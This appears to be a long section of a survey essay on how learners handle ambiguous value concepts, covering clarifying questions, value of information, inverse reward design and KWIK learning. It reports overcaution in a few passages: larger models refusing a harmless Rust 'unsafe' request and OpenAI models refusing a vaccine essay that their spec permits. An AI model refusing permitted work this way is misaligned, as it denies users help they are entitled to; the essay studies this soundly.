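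Tamkin and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, davinci, on 272 ambiguous sequences from four of the benchmark's six tasks. It then did as well as text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. Fine-tuning on similar sequences in which only one feature varied didn't help. Practice with ambiguous examples evidently taught the model a general ability to pick the right feature as evidence arrived. But it had to answer X or Y even when the examples left the answer undecided, so it could have earned the highest possible score without recognizing that it was guessing.

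Examples that are ambiguous to a model may also be clear to a person. In another test, people and models saw only two examples and an instruction that didn't mention the relevant feature, so most could only guess. But when the feature was negation ("may not be in the film studio"), people labeled every case correctly. The researchers suggest that negation stands out more to people than to models.

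*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested separately whether models recognize ambiguity and whether they act on it. It used ten models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and 1,000 questions based on real web searches. Of these, 575 had more than one reading, like "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question, they nearly always answered it. Even the two Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made the models ask even less often.

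The models may have been worse at detecting ambiguity than those recognition rates suggest. Many of them also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from a tendency to answer "ambiguous". GPT-4 had the opposite bias and correctly labeled about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

Su and Cardie also found that, compared with people, models too often attributed ambiguity to two things sharing a name and too rarely to scope, such as whether the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" should be a continent or a single battle. The ten good outcomes from one country are ambiguous in scope, because they don't show whether the labeler's concept applies outside that country.

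A user who sees only one confident answer cannot tell that the question had other readings. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model's answers to a Russian question that literally asks how long crows lay eggs for. The questioner meant the incubation time. With no examples in the prompt, the model gave the number of eggs. With one example, a question about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season, and with two examples it gave the incubation time. The examples changed which reading the model adopted, but none of its answers indicated that other readings were possible.

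### Training models to ask

One likely reason models seldom ask lies in how people rate them. The usual training method shows raters two or more possible replies and has them pick the best one. A complete answer tends to look better than a question, even if it answers something the user didn't mean. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore judge a reply by where the conversation ends up:

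1. The model proposes several replies to a question, which can include both direct answers and clarifying questions.
2. Simulated users, each with a different answer in mind, respond to each clarifying question.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
4. A reply earns a score equal to the share of users who received the answer they expected. If a direct answer and a clarifying question tie, the direct answer wins.

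Training then makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The next table shows results for Llama 3 on 1,960 test questions. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the model's answers matched the answers people gave for each reading.

| Version of Llama 3 | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Always asks, after learning from sample questions | 37.6 | 26.5 |
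| Always asks, with further training on ratings of single replies | 36.2 | 26.7 |
| Always asks, with further training on simulated outcomes | 42.9 | 31.7 |

Judging replies by their outcomes clearly worked better than judging the replies alone. But the gain over answering immediately was almost as large for clear questions (11.7 points) as for ambiguous ones (12.5 points), even though clear questions have only one reading. Some of the benefit of asking therefore came from extra information rather than from resolving ambiguity. The simulated users knew the answer they wanted, so their responses probably contained hints, even after the researchers discarded those that gave the answer away.

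The researchers also trained a version that could choose between asking and answering. For Llama 2, its choices agreed with human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same overall rate. A separate model trained only to decide when to ask reached 59.0%. The combined model was better at identifying when its direct answer would be right, but it had barely learned to detect ambiguity.

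Another approach is to train a model to imitate a learner that tracks its uncertainty. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user. Each of the 624 possible users had a different combination of preferences about price, duration, number of stops and departure time. The model wasn't told these preferences, but after each recommendation it learned which flight the user preferred. Most models performed little better after five rounds than after one.

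Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned some of the models on answers from an assistant that always picked the right flight, and others on answers from a Bayesian assistant that picked the best flight given what the user had chosen so far.

| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 without this training | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2, trained on correct choices | 50% | 61% |
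| Gemma 2, trained on the Bayesian assistant's choices | 57% | 76% |
| The Bayesian assistant itself | 58% | 81% |

Training on the Bayesian assistant's choices worked better than training on those of an assistant that always picks the right flight, even though the Bayesian assistant was often wrong early on. The always-correct assistant picks the right flight even in the first round, before the user has revealed anything, so its choices don't show how far the evidence supports a conclusion. Training on the Bayesian assistant's choices also helped in tasks the models hadn't practiced. Gemma's accuracy after the final round rose from 37% to 66% for hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% for product recommendations in a simulated web shop.

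The trained models also picked up some of the Bayesian assistant's uncertainty. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, measured how evenly the trained Gemma models spread probability across the three flights. This evenness correlated with the Bayesian assistant's uncertainty at 0.61 after Bayesian training, compared with 0.30 after training on correct choices. The researchers could also recover estimates of the user's preferences from the model's middle layers.

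An engineer could use an even spread of probability across the flights as a signal to ask the user a question. The signal would be imperfect, partly because the models put more probability on their top flight than the Bayesian assistant did. It would also cover only uncertainty among the possibilities used in training, which here were the 624 combinations the researchers had written down.

These models learned only by watching users choose, so they never had to ask questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the method to a Bayesian teacher that also picks questions. Models may lack this skill without such training. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, picked the most informative question 30% of the time in one task and 0.2% of the time in another when it hadn't been trained this way.

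### Where models disagree

People also convey values to language models through written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed document on how its models should behave. Such a document can leave cases undecided, just as a set of labels can. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for these cases by comparing many models. They reasoned that models trained on the principles will choose differently where the principles leave room for choice.

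The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew random pairs and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 such requests. For both values, a further model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The disagreement over a request x is

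D(x) = max(SD₁, SD₂)

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. If half the models score 5 on a value and the other half score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which is the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial differences across most of the models.

The researchers tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec to find out whether disagreement pointed to problems in the principles. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. In the table, an answer fails if the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

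| Requests | All five answers pass | All five answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When the researchers grouped requests by level of disagreement, the share on which all five answers broke the rules rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may not permit any answer. One request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model emphasized fairness and another the market, and both broke the principle of keeping an objective point of view. The Model Spec doesn't settle what an objective view of that question would be.

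The judges often disagreed as well. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The judge o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Both concepts of factual accuracy were plausible and consistent with the text of the Model Spec.

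Disagreement can have other causes, so it can only flag cases for people to check. For example, some larger models refused a programming request because it mentioned "unsafe" types, a standard feature of the language Rust, while smaller models correctly treated it as harmless. The judges were also not fully independent, because one of them, o3, was among the five models they assessed.

A more serious objection is that models can agree and all be wrong. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to the researchers, this broke the Model Spec's principles that no topic is off limits and that a model should present any point of view on request. Some readers will think the refusals were right and the principles need an exception. Either way, a search for disagreement between models would have missed the conflict. The models fail together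 on only 0.7% of the requests on which they agree, but if those requests are about 14 times as common as the most disputed ones, both groups will contain about the same number of joint failures.

Models trained on similar text can share blind spots, just as every network in an ensemble can learn to rely on the background of a picture. Suppose all twelve models saw the ten good outcomes from one country and concluded that people everywhere count. Their agreement might reflect an assumption common in their training text, and it wouldn't show whether this labeler shared it.

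## What should a learner ask, and can the answers settle the matter?

A learner that picks questions only by how much information the answers give could easily behave like the system in Soares's example, which asks about wind long before it asks about brains. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to people caring whether there is a breeze, and a 50% probability to people caring whether happy-looking figures have brains. A reliable answer to either question gives it 1 bit, so the two questions score the same.

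### What an answer is worth

The two questions differ in what the learner would do with the answers. Suppose the learner is choosing between helping real people and building a large number of smiling animatronic figures. Helping the people is worth 4 units whether or not brains matter. Building the figures is worth 10 if brains don't matter and −10 if they do, because the figures would use up things real people need.

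At even odds, the figures are worth 0 on average, so the learner will help the people. If the labeler answers that brains matter, the learner will still help the people. Only the answer "brains don't matter" would change its plan, for a gain of 6 units. That answer has a 50% chance, so the question is worth 3 units. The weather will be the same under both plans, so no answer about the breeze could change the choice, and that question is worth nothing.

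Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. For a question q, it is

VoI(q) = E_y[max_a EU(a | y)] − max_a EU(a)

EU(a) is the expected value of action a given what the learner believes now, and EU(a | y) is its expected value after the answer y. The first term averages over the possible answers. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this calculation to conversations with language models, subtracts a penalty for asking, and picks the question with the highest net value.

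The next table varies the learner's probability that brains don't matter. The learner stays evenly split about the breeze, so asking about it always yields 1 bit of information and always has zero value.

| Chance that brains don't matter | Plan without asking | Information from asking about brains (bits) | Value of asking about brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | help people | 1 | 3 |
| 80% | build figures | 0.72 | 2.8 |
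| 99% | build figures | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 100% | build figures | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, a learner that maximizes information would ask about the breeze first, even though it is about to build the figures. In the last row, a learner that has wrongly become certain assigns no value to asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that the value of information equals the information gain in the special case where the learner's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right hypothesis, asking questions carries no penalty, and it learns nothing from acting. A learner that chooses questions to maximize information gain is therefore treating knowledge of the concept as its only goal.

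Some recent systems still select questions by information alone. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a user's request, groups the answers by meaning, and chooses the clarifying question that should reduce the spread of answers most. This avoids questions about details that wouldn't change any answer. But the method ignores the stakes, so a choice between two shades of paint counts as much as a choice between two medicines.

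People may be more sensitive to stakes. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask for clarification when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve with full information.

The formula also assumes that the learner will make the best use of the answer. *CLEAT* (2026) points out that an agent may ignore an answer, which makes the question useless, or misuse it, which can do harm even when asking takes no time or effort. It therefore trains a controller to predict how much a question would improve the actual agent's results, compared with letting the agent carry on and ask any questions of its own.

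Calculating the value of information doesn't fully solve Soares's problem, because the stakes in the example came from the learner's own beliefs. If the learner thought a breeze might matter as much as a brain, and could choose a breezy site for its plan, it would have as much reason to ask about one as the other. It needs some idea of how much people are likely to care about each. Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of humans may already have the data to work this out, and that the hard part would be getting it to use the data in exactly the right way.

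A commenter on Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* similarly argues that the problem seems to be one of motivation, since a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two rival classifications. Another commenter replies that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user "wants", can't rely on having solved that problem already. The system could use its easier inferences to guide the harder ones, but someone would have to work out how far to trust the first inferences.

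### Questions about rewards

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, an early approach that dealt with reward functions, which score outcomes for a machine. The robot treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training environment. Suppose the designer tested the reward on maps with grass and dirt, and the robot later comes across lava. The reward would have worked well on those maps whatever value it gave to lava, so the robot should treat that value as unknown. If it plans cautiously, it will go around the lava.

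In 2018, Sören Mindermann and colleagues added questions to the original method. Their active version uses expected information gain to choose a small set of possible reward functions, and the designer then picks the one that would work best in the training environment. It did substantially better in new environments than the original method. The designer can compare imperfect rewards, and each comparison reveals more than a single finished reward would. But both methods express rewards in terms of features that somebody has already listed, so a question can cover lava only if lava is on the list.

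### Language models as interviewers

Language models made it possible to ask about things that nobody had listed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 interview people for up to five minutes, an approach they called generative active task elicitation (GATE). The interviews covered which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions, or made up cases for the person to label. It then predicted the person's verdicts on new cases.

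Some of the study's 388 participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. Interviews led to better predictions than paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on all three topics, though there were too few participants to confirm this for the moral topic. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

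The bread interviews show why generated questions are useful for value concepts. GPT-4 asked one person whether stealing is ethical if you can afford the loaf but the store is closed, a case few people would think to include in a training set. Another participant said that stealing from a large corporation to feed a family was fine but that doing it to get back at the corporation would be a problem, a distinction that a yes-or-no answer would have left out.

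GPT-4 chose these questions without any explicit calculation. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, suspected that language models are better at solving a task than at thinking of good questions about it. Their method uses the first skill to make up for the second:

1. The model produces a varied sample of solutions that fit everything the user has specified.
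2. It proposes several questions.
3. It works out how each question would be answered if each solution were the right one.
4. It asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly, then adds the user's answer to the specification and repeats the process.

With 20 solutions, a question that splits them 10 to 10 yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them 19 to 1 yields only 0.29 bits.

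The researchers tested this on a guessing game with 15 animals and ten questions per game. Choosing from five candidate questions by information gain worked better than asking the model for one question or asking it to pick the best of five. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the older GPT-3.5. In a second experiment, the models wrote programs and could ask about up to four test cases. Selecting the test cases by information gain again led to more correct programs.

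Treating all the sampled solutions as equally likely worked much better than weighting them by the model's probabilities, which tended to favor the wrong animals. The drawback of equal weights for a value concept is that a question about wind would look as good as possible if half of the sampled concepts mentioned wind. In practice a language model would rarely propose such concepts, so the ranking would depend mostly on which concepts it samples. As in Ellis's system, the sample could also leave out a serious rival. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method also leaves someone else to decide whether the task is ambiguous and when to stop asking.

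### Two robots that ask about what their teachers left out

Two studies from 2026 tried to detect gaps in a person's teaching. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person guides a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to control it.

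The robot's model of the person gives a movement τ the probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the movement. If the product is zero, the demonstrations can't show which factor is zero.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are controlling it. It judges the variation by comparing it with simulations in which the demonstrator either controlled the feature or ignored it. It then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations that take that feature into account. When it learns from all the demonstrations together, it gives each feature more weight in those where the person was presumably paying attention to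 that feature.

The simulations must match how the examples arose. The ten good outcomes from one country vary little in nationality. If the simulated examples came from the whole world, the labeler would seem to have carefully controlled for nationality, and the learner would see no gap to ask about. A learner that wrongly assumes strong sampling makes this mistake.

The robot also needed to avoid questions about irrelevant objects. The researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to a simulated table and asked GPT-5.2 which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task. The robot ignored the rest, and its targeted requests still improved learning faster than requests about random features. This filter is practical, but the researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to rule out any feature whose importance was unclear, so the robot would never ask about those features.

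Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions, in varying order. The table shows how much their new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned behavior, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible movements.

| How the robot asked for help | Average change in quality | Participants who liked it best |
|---|---|---|
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 | 5 |
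| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 | 5 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 2 |

The difference was statistically reliable but small, and much of it came from the weighting. Without the extra weight, even the demonstrations given after an explanation lowered quality by 0.017. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically reliable. The weighting is justified, though, only if the robot has told the person what to focus on, because people who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn.

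The study didn't test whether the robot could tell inattention from indifference. The researchers told participants in advance that all four features mattered, and the explanation always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations of it.

Asking for new demonstrations burdens someone who has already found them hard to give. In a follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two movements and asks which is better. It chooses each pair by information gain, but first adjusts its beliefs. It keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have almost no value. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the most informative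 questions are about them.

In simulations, this improved the learned behavior by 13.0% over standard preference learning after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one setting. But if the robot misclassified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started from a worse position.

Another 12 people answered ten questions on each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Adjusting the beliefs and telling people which feature to attend to each reliably improved learning, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. As before, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether it could find them.

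In the simulations, explanations that directed people's attention helped at first when only one feature needed clarifying, but performance declined as questions accumulated. Someone who considers only the distance from a person when answering doesn't show how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. For a value concept, a labeler might answer "Do people abroad count?" with a clear "yes" without showing what they would give up for those people.

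### Values and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behavior alone can't separate what people value from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Someone who always loses at checkers to a six-year-old may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Any behavior fits many such combinations of values and ways of choosing. Preferring the simplest combination doesn't help, because some very simple ones are absurd, such as one in which a person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do. A learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't get from their behavior.

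Labels are less exposed to this problem than ordinary behavior, because the labeler is trying to state a verdict. The learner doesn't have to work out what plan the person was following or how well they carried it out. But a label still depends on what the labeler believes about the case, not only on what they value. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because in the video it appeared to be holding it.

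Lang and Forré propose that a learner should treat a label as a rating of what the person believed they were seeing. In their model, a person rates a case by adding up the values of the features they believe it has. Suppose a labeler looks at photographs of smiling figures, believes they all have brains, and rates each one 1. If a is the value of looking happy and b is the value of having a brain, the learner knows only that a + b = 1, no matter how many such photographs the labeler rates. If the labeler then gives a 0 to a smiling figure they believe is a machine with no brain, the learner can conclude that a = 0 and b = 1.

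Lang and Forré prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears when the labeler's beliefs about the cases shown linearly span every combination of features that can occur. The beliefs can be false, as long as the learner knows what they are. If half of the figures in the photographs were machines and the labeler hadn't noticed, a learner that ignored beliefs would see identical ratings for both kinds and conclude that brains don't matter. Nobody has a complete list of a labeler's beliefs, and Lang and Forré have so far only proposed using large AI models to approximate them.

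So Armstrong and Mindermann's result still partly applies to labels. The learner has to assume that verdicts follow from the labeler's values and beliefs, and more labels of the same kind can't confirm this, because someone who always misjudges a certain kind of case will give the same labels as someone who values it differently. But a query can change what the labeler knows. If the learner points out that one of the smiling figures has no brain and the verdict changes, the first verdict probably reflected a false belief.

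Labelers may also be unsure. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers that let a person correct intermediate judgments, such as whether a chest X-ray shows a lung lesion. Designers of such systems usually assume that the person is certain and right. The systems benefited much less from corrections with simulated uncertainty. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training did harm. A learner that asks about value concepts should let people answer "probably" or "I don't know", and its training should include such answers.

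### More than one concept

The discussion so far has assumed that there is one right concept for the learner to find, but the labelers may not share one. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States to compare animals or politicians, with questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice, and the two answers matched 88% of the time. The researchers grouped people by their patterns of answers, allowing for this inconsistency, and estimated how many groups exist in the whole population. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning.

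The chance that two random people had the same variant of a concept ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, gave similar results. For example, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

These variants may not be different concepts in the relevant sense, because people can disagree about what a penguin resembles and still agree on which birds are penguins. The numbers therefore don't measure how often two labelers would disagree about a case. Li and colleagues' interviews provide more direct evidence. Participants' answers to the test questions had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as for a question that 77% of people answer one way and 23% the other.

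Careful annotators can still disagree. In 2024, Michael Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which annotators disagreed about which of a language model's answers they preferred. They traced most of the disagreements to causes such as unclear requests and differing tastes in style, and found that standard reward models wrongly treat such disagreement as noise.

A learner that gives a case a 50% chance of being "good" may therefore lack data, or it may be trying to learn a single concept when there are several. It can find out which by asking several people about the case twice each. The table applies only if people answer carefully and don't repeat their first answer from memory.

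| Situation | Same person gives the same answer twice | Two people give the same answer | What a query can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers share a concept the learner hasn't identified | 100% | 100% | identify the concept |
| Each labeler is torn | 50% | 50% | show that the case is unsettled |
| Half hold one concept and half another | 100% | 50% | show which concept each person holds |

The recovery of a nurse abroad could belong in the first row or the third. If all the labelers think people everywhere count, one answer is enough. If half think only compatriots count, more answers will measure the split more precisely but won't make the concept more definite.

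For some tasks, the learner can keep a separate concept for each person. For example, GPT-4 could recommend different articles to different participants. But a plan that benefits one country at another's expense affects everyone at once, so somebody has to decide whose concept applies or find a compromise. The learner can inform that decision by asking people for their reasons and what they would accept, but the person who answers first shouldn't settle it for everyone.

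In other cases a person may not have a settled concept to report. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The learner could show the person both answers and ask which to keep, but the reply might be a new decision. Li and colleagues checked whether being interviewed changed people's later judgments and found no sign that it did. However, they compared the overall share of "yes" answers between groups, so changes in opposite directions could have canceled out.

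Asking one labeler whether others agree is unlikely to give a learner a reliable answer. Marti and colleagues asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they did. The average guess was about two thirds across most levels of actual agreement, even for answers that almost nobody else gave.

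## When should a learner defer, and what can be guaranteed?

A learner should defer when it expects to lose more by acting than by asking. If p is the chance that acting is a mistake, L is the loss from that mistake, and c is the cost of a question, it should ask whenever

p × L > c

After three labeled examples, the learner in the one-country case puts the chance that people abroad count at 6%. Suppose its plan would do 1,000 units of harm if they count, and asking a question would do 1 unit. The expected harm is 60 units from acting and 1 from asking, so the learner should ask. With these numbers, it should ask whenever that chance is above 0.1%.

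The rule assumes somebody can answer in time. If nobody can, the learner has to compare acting with holding off, which gives up whatever good the plan would have done.

The rule also relies on the learner's estimate of p, which can be far too low if the learner is wrong about how the labeler chose the examples. Learning theorists have therefore looked for guarantees that don't depend on the learner's confidence.

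### Learning without a wrong answer

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, proposed a demanding standard for such a learner, which they called KWIK. It works like a game:

1. The learner receives a hypothesis space H, and an adversary picks the right concept from it.
2. In each round, the adversary presents a case.
3. The learner either gives a verdict or answers "I don't know".
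4. If it answers "I don't know", it sees the right label. If it gives a verdict, it sees nothing, and a single wrong verdict makes the whole run a failure.

The learner must keep the probability of a failed run below a set limit. It must also keep the number of times it outputs "I don't know" below a fixed bound, whatever cases the adversary presents.

If H is finite and the labels contain no noise, a simple elimination algorithm meets this standard. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. If they all agree about a new case, it predicts the label they agree on. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", sees the label and discards the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each "I don't know" therefore removes at least one hypothesis but never the correct one, so the learner can say it at most |H| − 1 times.

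Suppose a learner has four hypotheses about whose recovery from an illness is good: citizens, residents, all people, or all people and animals. The labeler has the last one in mind.

| Who recovers | Hypotheses that say "good" | Hypotheses that say "not good" | Learner's answer | Hypothesis eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen living at home | all four | none | good | none |
| A citizen living abroad | citizens; people; people and animals | residents | I don't know | residents |
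| A foreigner living at home | people; people and animals | citizens | I don't know | citizens |
| A foreigner living abroad | people; people and animals | none | good | none |
| A dog | people and animals | people | I don't know | people |

The learner returned "I don't know" three times, the maximum for four hypotheses, and made no mistakes. It classified the foreigner living abroad correctly without having seen a label for anyone like that, because both remaining hypotheses gave the same answer.

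The bound can be far smaller than the number of possible cases. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where a fight breaks out if a certain patron is there, unless another patron, a peacemaker, is also there. With 10 patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that only memorized results might need to see every one. But there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so a learner that eliminates pairs says "I don't know" at most 89 times.

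For some concepts, a learner that must never be wrong may have to defer extremely often. Suppose an outcome is good only if it meets every condition on an unknown list, drawn from n possible conditions. A learner that is allowed mistakes can guess "not good" when unsure, and it will make at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues note that a KWIK learner, which can say "I don't know" but must never be wrong, may need to say it on the order of 2^(n/2) times. With 40 possible conditions, that is roughly a million times, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that guesses. The number is so large because the learner can conclude from each "not good" label only that at least one of the missing conditions was on the list.

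Label noise adds to the cost. If labelers call a case "good" with some unknown probability, Li and colleagues' method estimates that probability to within ε, with a chance of failure δ, after

(1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

labels. To get within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the learner needs about 185 labels for that one case.

Elimination can also work when H is infinite. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly crosses a small network of roads. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It takes the middle route first. If it then explains the costs it saw by weighting every feature equally, it will predict 13 for the middle route and 14 for the top one. It will keep taking the middle route forever, and each trip will confirm its prediction, although the top route costs only 12.

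A KWIK learner instead works out which costs follow from those it has already observed. If it has seen the costs of two roads, it can compute the cost of any road whose features are the sum or difference of theirs. The features of one road on the top route can't be built this way, so the learner detects that this road's cost is still unknown and tries the route. This can happen at most three times, once for each weight. Trying a road does little harm, but a learner that is similarly undecided about a value concept should ask.

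### What other methods promise

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies similar reasoning to translating questions into database queries. Its system answers only if every mapping from words to query terms that fits the training data gives the same output. After training on "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can translate "area of Ohio" by adding the second and third examples and subtracting the first.

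Khani and colleagues proved that the system can compare just two of the mappings that fit the examples, chosen at random in a suitable way, instead of listing them all. If any of the fitting mappings disagree about an input, these two will also disagree with probability 1. This works because the mappings are linear. Two neural networks trained from different random starting weights don't have this guarantee, since both may learn to rely on the background of a picture.

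On GeoQuery, a standard benchmark for such systems, every answer the system gave was right, even though the data broke some of the method's assumptions. It recovered the complete query for 59% of the questions and declined the rest. Unlike a KWIK learner, it starts with a fixed training set and has no limit on how often it may decline. But no method that uses the same family of mappings could answer more questions without risking a mistake.

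Two more common methods give weaker guarantees. Selective classification lets an ordinary classifier decline the cases it is least confident about. The designer uses held-out labeled cases to set the confidence threshold so that, for example, at most 1% of the answers are wrong. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels for each case instead of a single label. As Taylor and colleagues explain, the set will contain the right label about 95% of the time, or whatever share is chosen, if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. A set with two labels is a sign of ambiguity.

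| Method | What it assumes | What it promises | What it may do with a tank under cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| KWIK learning | The right concept is in H, and somebody answers every "I don't know" | Almost certainly no wrong verdicts, and a limited number of questions | Ask, if H contains both "tank" and "bright" |
| Unanimous prediction | The right concept is in the family of mappings | No wrong verdicts | Decline, if the family contains both concepts |
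| Selective classification | New cases come from the same source as the held-out ones | A limited error rate among the cases it answers | Confidently answer "no tank" |
| Conformal prediction | Old and new cases are exchangeable | The right label is in the set for a chosen share of cases | Return a set that contains only "no tank" |

The guarantees in the last two rows concern averages. Suppose one new photograph in 1,000 shows a tank under cloud. Getting all of these wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to a classifier's error rate, so the classifier can meet a 95% guarantee and still fail on every case that would reveal its mistake. Taylor and colleagues consider a 95% guarantee insufficient where even one error could be highly undesirable. They also note that exchangeability is a strong assumption, only slightly weaker than assuming that all the cases are independent draws from one source.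 Exchangeability fails if an enemy starts disguising its tanks after learning about the classifier.

### When the right concept is missing

KWIK learning and unanimous prediction avoid this problem with averages, but they rely on realizability, the assumption that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers. Suppose the learner has only two hypotheses, that citizens count and that residents count, while the labeler thinks that all people count. The first case is the recovery of a citizen living abroad. The hypotheses disagree, so the learner outputs "I don't know", and the labeler marks the recovery as good. This eliminates the "residents" hypothesis. The next case is the recovery of a foreigner living abroad. With only the "citizens" hypothesis left, the learner outputs "not good" with complete certainty, although the labeler would call this recovery good.

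If the only possible labels are "good" and "not good", a KWIK learner using the elimination algorithm can't discover that the right concept is missing from its hypotheses. It would discover this only if it ran out of hypotheses. But it sees a label only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, so each label matches at least one of them, and some hypothesis survives whatever the labeler answers.

Under Li and colleagues' definition of KWIK, the limit on "I don't know" should hold even when the right concept is outside H, so the learner must still stop asking at some point, although its verdicts no longer have to be accurate. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt the framework to this situation.

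One partial remedy is to check some verdicts at random even when all the hypotheses agree. If the learner checks 1% of cases, it will on average give 99 wrong verdicts about foreigners living abroad before a check exposes the error. Unless the learner dismisses the new label as noise, it then has no hypotheses left and can conclude that something is missing from H.

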